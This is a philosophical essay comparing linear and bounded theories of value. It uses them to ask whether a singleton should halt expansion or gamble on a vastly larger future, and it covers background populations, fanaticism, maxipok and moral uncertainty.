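A gamble can be better than the alternative and still not be one that somebody should take. Forethought notes that a person could hope for the gamble but think it wrong to choose, because it puts other people's lives at great risk. A singleton could therefore believe that a one in a billion chance of Equal expansion is better than Halt, but that it has no right to risk everyone's lives for it. This would make the singleton much less dangerous, though it would still have reason to expand whenever it could do so safely.

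### A ceiling on value

On the total view, value rises in a straight line with total wellbeing. A bounded view bends the line so that it approaches a ceiling. One simple formula is

*V* = 1 − exp(−*W*/*k*)

where *W* is the total wellbeing in a future and *k* sets how quickly extra wellbeing stops mattering. The term exp(−*W*/*k*) shrinks towards zero as *W* grows, so *V* gets ever closer to 1. In one of its illustrations, Forethought gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.8 on bounded views. Halt gets the same score if *k* is about 5 × 10¹⁹.

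| Future | Linear view | Bounded view |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |
| Halt, but with everyone at 20 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.33 |
| Halt | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.80 |
| A civilisation twice the size of Halt | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.96 |
| Equal expansion | 1 | Practically 1 |

On the bounded view, a gamble between Equal expansion and Extinction needs at least an 80% chance of success to beat Halt, while on the linear view any chance above one in ten billion is enough. Under the bounded view, a civilisation twice the size of Halt achieves most of the value still to be gained, and one ten times the size is within a ten-millionth of the ceiling.

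The two views also differ on which failures matter most. If a dictator forbids expansion and also reduces everyone's wellbeing from 80 to 20, the ban accounts for nearly all the loss on the linear view. On the bounded view, the ban lowers value by 0.2 and the oppression lowers it by 0.47, which is closer to how most of us would judge the dictator.

A ceiling on value doesn't remove the Repugnant Conclusion, because Crowded expansion has the greatest total wellbeing and still ranks first. But the ceiling makes its lead over Equal expansion so small that no realistic risk would be worth taking to get Crowded expansion instead.

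### When the rest of the universe counts

Humanity may share the universe with aliens. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) reports that the universe is at least 150 times as large as the part we could ever reach, and there is no known upper limit. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, every alien life counts towards it. Forethought objects that humanity could then change the total only slightly, and that a smooth value curve is almost straight over such a small range.

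Suppose alien civilisations have a total wellbeing of 8 × 10³¹, a hundred times that of Equal expansion. If their lives haven't already brought the universe close to its ceiling, *k* must be something like 10³². With that *k*, Equal expansion adds about ten billion times as much value as Halt does, as on the linear view.

Tarsney and Thomas proved that many other theories behave similarly when there is a large enough "background population", meaning lives that our choices can't affect. With a large enough background, the average view gives the same verdicts as a critical-level view whose critical level is the background's average wellbeing. There may have been enough past animals for this to matter. They estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates in the past 500 million years.

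The average view ranks Halt and Equal expansion equally if we count only future people, but counting past vertebrates breaks the tie. If those vertebrates had an average wellbeing of 0, the average over all of history is about 0.16 in Halt and almost 80 in Equal expansion. A singleton that cares about averages then has a strong reason to expand, unless it thinks that animals don't count or that the past is irrelevant.

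A defender of bounded value has a good reply, at least with the exponential formula. If *k* stays at 5 × 10¹⁹, the alien lives multiply the value of everything humanity could add by the same tiny factor, which cancels out when we compare gambles. Equal expansion therefore still needs an 80% chance of success whether the universe is empty or crowded. Most other curves don't have this property. For example, *W*/(*W* + *k*) with *k* at 2 × 10¹⁹ also gives Halt a value of 0.8 in an empty universe, but including the aliens lowers the required chance of success to about one in ten billion.

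A drawback of the reply is that if alien lives have already brought the universe's value almost to its upper bound, everything humanity could ever do would add almost nothing. Preventing human extinction would still be better than causing it, but either would matter less than keeping a minor promise, if promises matter in their own right.

### A ceiling on what humanity adds

We could instead put the ceiling on the difference that humanity makes, and ignore what happens elsewhere. Forethought compares this to caring about one bubble rising from the ocean floor, however many others there are. This view fits the intuition about common-sense utopia much better, but it conflicts with the principle of stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some level.

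Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) illustrated the conflict with a coin toss in *On the desire to make a difference*, and we can adapt their example to Halt. In our version, a distant civilisation will flourish if a coin lands heads and die if it lands tails. Humanity can choose either Halt for certain or a gamble that fails on heads and succeeds on tails. The table gives the total wellbeing in the universe, with Halt's total as the unit.

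| Humanity's choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 2 | 1 |
| Gamble | 1 | 2.1 |

Choosing Halt gives the universe an even chance of 1 or 2, while the gamble gives it an even chance of 1 or 2.1. But humanity's own contribution is 1 for certain with Halt, and either 0 or 2.1 with the gamble. Under the bounded formula, Halt has a value of 0.8 and the gamble about 0.48, so Halt ranks higher even though the gamble is clearly better for the universe.

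This example is contrived, because humanity succeeds only when the aliens fail. But a preference for safe contributions can also do great damage when many agents share it. Suppose that a thousand civilisations each choose between Halt and an even chance of Equal expansion or extinction. If they all use the bounded formula, they all choose Halt. If they all gambled instead, about 500 would expand, and the universe would contain five billion times as much wellbeing. The chance that they would all die out is less than one in 10³⁰⁰.

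Greaves and colleagues concluded that people with such preferences aren't acting purely out of benevolence, defined as wanting the world to be better, whoever improves it. They didn't conclude that the preferences are always wrong, because benevolence may not be all that matters. A government has special duties to the people it governs, and those people may reasonably refuse to die for the sake of an average across a thousand civilisations. This gives a singleton a respectable reason to choose Halt, but it isn't evidence that Halt is nearly as good as Equal expansion.

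### Adding up good and bad lives

The examples so far contain no misery. Once there is some, a bounded theory has to combine it with the good.

One method puts a ceiling on the value of the good lives and a floor on the value of the bad ones, then adds the two. Suppose that one settler in ten billion in Equal expansion lives at −80. The good lives score almost 1. The 10¹⁸ miserable lives score −0.8, because there are as many of them as people in Halt. The whole future is therefore worth 0.2, far less than Halt. Forethought makes the same point with stars. If good lives around one star are enough for a mostly great future, then misery in one part in 10²² of a civilisation that fills every accessible star is enough to prevent one. The same fraction of the world's current wealth is a few millionths of a cent.

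Forethought treats this as a reason to doubt that great futures are easy to reach, but it is also an argument for staying small. If one life in a million is miserable everywhere, Halt loses almost no value, because its misery is tiny compared with *k*. Equal expansion loses so much that it scores about the same as Extinction. On this view, the best possible civilisation is about nine times the size of Halt, so a singleton should stop expanding at that size. But it is hard to believe that a universe in which 999,999 people in every million have excellent lives is no better than an empty one.

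The other method subtracts the bad from the good first and then applies the ceiling. This is more forgiving, since a large surplus of happiness makes up for some misery, but it has a problem that Forethought calls "scale tipping". Suppose that half of 10²⁸ settlers live at 80 and half at −80. They cancel out, and the future scores 0, no better than extinction. Adding the population of Halt, one happy person for every ten billion settlers, raises the score to 0.8, which is nearly as good as possible.

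A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* suggested avoiding this by multiplying average wellbeing by a bounded function of the number of people. MacAskill agreed that this avoids scale tipping, and replied that it is the simplest kind of variable-value view, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed. In the example, adding Halt's population leaves average wellbeing close to zero, so the score also stays close to zero.

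This version fits the intuition about Halt fairly well. If Halt's population reaches 80% of the maximum value for population size, Halt scores 64, Equal expansion 80, Unequal expansion about 800 and Crowded expansion about 1. A singleton would need an 80% chance of success to gamble Halt for Equal expansion, but only an 8% chance for Unequal expansion. The theory limits the value of more people but not of better lives. MacAskill pointed out that it still gives these results only if we leave out the rest of the universe, and that it probably makes near-term extinction look attractive once we consider very bad futures.

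Very bad futures are a problem for any view that puts a ceiling on value, since a floor on badness seems wrong. Forethought imagines a solar system full of beings in agony, and a technology that will either end their suffering painlessly or multiply the number of victims by ten. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only when the chance of a painless end is above 90%. But if the situation is already close to a floor, multiplying the victims by ten makes it barely worse, so even a small chance of ending the suffering would justify the risk.

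If value has no lower bound, the worst futures are far worse than the best are good. Suppose that disvalue grows in proportion to the amount of misery, so that a hell the size of Halt is worth −0.8 and one the size of Equal expansion is worth −8 billion. Going from Halt to Equal expansion gains only 0.2, so a one in 40 billion chance of the larger hell cancels that gain. Forethought concludes that such views may favour human extinction, though possibly not if aliens would otherwise settle the same galaxies and might do even worse.

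A defender of bounded value could instead conclude that civilisation should survive but stay small. If a ban kept people from ever leaving the solar system or simulating vast numbers of minds there, the worst possible outcome would be about as bad as Halt is good. Survival would then be worthwhile as long as the good outcome was more likely. But the ban would have to be extremely reliable, because a one in ten billion chance that it failed and led to the larger hell would outweigh the value of Halt.

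### Reckless and timid theories

Every alternative to bounded value has serious problems too. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that any theory of uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive.

Imagine that a singleton has secured Halt. It can accept a 0.1% risk of extinction in exchange for a future a million times as large. That seems like a good trade. It then gets another offer on the same terms, and another. After 20,000 trades, the chance of survival is about two in a billion, though the prize is unimaginably large. (No real universe has room for it, but the example tests the theories, not the engineering.)

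- A reckless theory approves of every trade and ends with almost certain extinction.
- A timid theory rejects a trade somewhere along the way, which means giving up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk.
- A non-transitive theory can approve of each trade on its own and still prefer Halt to the final result, so "better than" doesn't carry over from one step to the next.

The linear view is reckless, and the exponential formula becomes timid very quickly. Under the exponential formula, the first trade, which raises the value from 0.8 to 0.999, is worth making, but the second is not, because there is almost nothing left to gain.

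Philosophers call a theory fanatical if, for any modest good that is certain, it prefers a tiny chance of a great enough good. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argued that avoiding fanaticism has severe drawbacks. One is that our rankings may depend on remote events we can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. The exponential formula avoids this drawback as long as our prospects are independent of those events, for the same reason that it can ignore aliens.

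Others have defended the middle ground. *In Defence of Moderation* answers that the arguments for fanaticism cause trouble for some moderate theories, but not for the more plausible ones. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney argues that the intuitions against fanaticism can't all be right, because together they conflict with very plausible principles, such as that any outcome can be made better or worse. He recommends an intermediate position to people who dislike fanaticism. These arguments show that a bounded view's odd results are a weak reason to return to the linear view, whose own results are at least as odd. They don't show that the ceiling is low enough for Halt to be close to it.

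### When safety makes the future worse

Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Forethought argued that this is good advice only if futures are dichotomous, with nearly all of them either close to worthless or close to some very high value. If they are, the only way to do much good is to move the future from the bad group to the good one.

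To test this, the paper divides the impact of an action into two parts. Let *P*₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do nothing special, and *K*₀ the expected value of the future if we avoid it. Let *P*₁ and *K*₁ be the same quantities if we take the action. Then

Impact = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The first part, existential impact, comes from making catastrophe less likely. The second, trajectory impact, comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe.

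In the main example, small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone, and there is a 1% chance that someone will use them this century. A strong world government, which is a kind of singleton, would reduce the risk to zero. It would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. If the future is worth 1 without this government, the existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05. Creating the government therefore reduces the value of the future by 0.04 overall, but following maxipok would still mean creating it, because a 5% loss isn't drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe.

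The government would be worth having if the risk of extinction were above 5%. But a singleton's founders might estimate that risk fairly well and still have almost no idea how much value a loss of diversity destroys, so the example is hard to apply in practice.

We can apply the same method to a singleton that guarantees survival by banning expansion. Suppose civilisation would reach Equal expansion without the ban if it survived. On the linear view, the ban is worthwhile only if the chance of surviving without it is below one in ten billion. On the bounded view, it is worthwhile whenever that chance is below 80%. Many people who worry about extinction would consider 80% a realistic chance of survival, so whether the ban is worthwhile could depend on whether value has a ceiling.

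Bostrom had defended the dichotomy by suggesting that sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best path. Forethought doubts this, because a dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Very rich people might also spend their galaxies on themselves. Someone who wanted to be the richest would stop wanting more once they were, but a society full of such people would never have enough, because they can't all be the richest.

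Another defence of the dichotomy is that value has a ceiling low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it. The ceiling would also have to be high enough that the world isn't near it already. The defence also fails if there is no limit to how bad a future can be, because preventing some of the misery in a very bad future could then do a great deal of good even if that future stayed very bad.

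A third defence supposes that the best use of resources is vastly better than any other. Even Equal expansion might then be nearly worthless compared with a universe full of the best kind of mind. Forethought is agnostic about this, but points out that different groups may control different galaxies. If people who pursue the best use end up with 30% of the resources, the future gets about 30% of the possible value, which is neither nearly worthless nor close to the best possible. All the proposed divisions of the cosmos would produce intermediate results like this.

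There are ways to improve the future other than preventing catastrophe. Forethought suggests avoiding bad lock-ins and improving any that happen. A permanent ban on expansion would be such a lock-in under almost any theory, whether or not it counts as a catastrophe.

### Choosing when the theory is uncertain

A singleton that can't tell whether value has a ceiling still has to decide what to do. It could average the scores each option gets under different theories, weighted by how likely it thinks each theory is. But the theories don't share a unit, and the choice of a common unit can determine which option scores highest.

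Suppose the singleton thinks the linear and bounded views are equally likely. If it assumes that both views put the same value on the whole step from Extinction to Equal expansion, Halt has an average score of 0.4, and a gamble needs a 40% chance of success to beat it. If it instead assumes that both put the same value on the first good life in an otherwise empty future, Equal expansion is worth billions of times more on the linear view than on the bounded one, and the gamble needs only about a 1.5 in ten billion chance of success. Even if the singleton is 99% sure that value is bounded, the gamble needs only a five in a billion chance.

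Forethought considers a similar choice under three views of value. The first has no bounds, the second has a ceiling and a floor, and the third has only a ceiling. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the first view and 0.8 on the other two. The worst feasible future is worth −1 on the first two and −10,000 on the third. The singleton can choose between two policies.

- The cautious policy has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a best future and a 5% chance of extinction.
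- The bold policy has a 70% chance of a best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

If dystopia means the worst feasible future and the three views are equally likely, the average scores are as follows. Only scores in the same row are comparable.

| What the views agree on | Cautious policy | Bold policy |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
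| The gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| The badness of misery where neither view has a floor, and the value of happiness where both have a ceiling | 167 | 1,667 |

The cautious policy wins by far in the first row, and the bold one wins in the other two. Forethought also tried a statistical method that gives each view the same spread of scores across possible futures, and found the cautious policy only slightly ahead.

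The method in the first row is one of the easier ones to criticise. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this method would have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its former weight in everyday decisions, simply because the best future had become so much larger, which seems absurd.

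But under methods that avoid this, the linear view tends to determine nearly every conclusion. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, points out that averaging across moral theories is also prone to fanaticism, in that a theory with enormous stakes can dominate even if it is probably false. A theory with still larger stakes can then dominate that one, and Forethought warns that the series may have no end, which would leave the average undefined.

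Forethought tentatively concludes that unbounded views should have more influence when all the options are better than extinction. It also mentions the reply that advocates of the linear view, if they could choose where to use their influence, would prefer worlds that can hold far more value than ours, perhaps an infinite amount, and might give up most of their influence here. No one has found a method that settles the question, so a singleton that claimed to have resolved its moral uncertainty by calculation would deserve suspicion.

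### What intuitions can establish

Much of the case for a low ceiling on value rests on how people feel about imagined gambles, and the evidence about those feelings is thin. In straw polls, Forethought found that people generally wouldn't accept a 50% chance of death in exchange for a chance at an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. This may show that they don't think bliss is worth much more than ordinary life, or only that they are afraid to die.

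A pair of thought experiments separates the two. In both, the safe option is ten years as good as the best moments of your life so far. In the first, the alternative is a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible for any mind, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad. In the second, it is three days of that experience for certain, followed by almost ten neutral years. Neither alternative involves dying, and the second involves no risk. Forethought thinks the safe option is better, or at least not clearly worse, in both cases, which suggests that we don't regard the best possible experiences as a thousand times better than our own best moments.

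However, in a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), which Forethought cites, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and many gave much higher ratios. If human experiences vary this much in intensity, other kinds of mind might be capable of far more intense ones. That would raise the value of Unequal expansion, but it wouldn't show that additional lives at 80 are worth having.

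We can remove the risk from the question about Halt in the same way. On the bounded view, adding all the settlers of Equal expansion is worth 0.2, the same as raising everyone in Halt from about 46 to 80. Someone who thinks these two improvements are about equally good has a reason, unrelated to fear of extinction, to accept a ceiling. If they refuse the gamble but think adding the settlers matters far more, they are probably averse to risk and don't believe in a low ceiling.

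Even careful answers may be unreliable at this scale because, as Huemer argued, people respond poorly to large numbers. They often offer a charity about the same amount however many individuals it would help. Forethought also compares our judgements about utopia to the way people adapt to good fortune. We think one more thing would make our lives almost perfect, but once we have it we notice how much else could improve. People who grew up in common-sense utopia might likewise see how much better life could be.

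They might also fail to notice what was missing. Forethought suggests that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that one very low score makes the total value low. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034. Halt could have such a flaw without anyone being unhappy, for instance if its people had excellent experiences but no real control over their lives.

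A reader of the essay's summary objected that if value is this fragile, fixing one factor will still leave the others wrong. The greatest opportunities would then be in worlds where things tend to go right anyway and someone prevents a disaster such as a permanent dictatorship. The reply was that the objection holds if there are a hundred factors, but that with five it may be possible to fix the last one or improve all of them together.

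Intuitions are more reliable about Halt itself than about how it ranks among futures we can't imagine. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a 2026 online discussion, Moorhouse warned against treating a future with a tiny fraction of the possible value as hollow, because its joy and freedom would be real and could far exceed all the good humanity has achieved so far. He also thought that a less demanding outlook was "not totally doomed". Someone with this outlook might need only their own part of the universe to go well and the rest to contain nothing morally repugnant. They could be satisfied with Halt, but would have no reason to stop others from filling distant galaxies with good lives.
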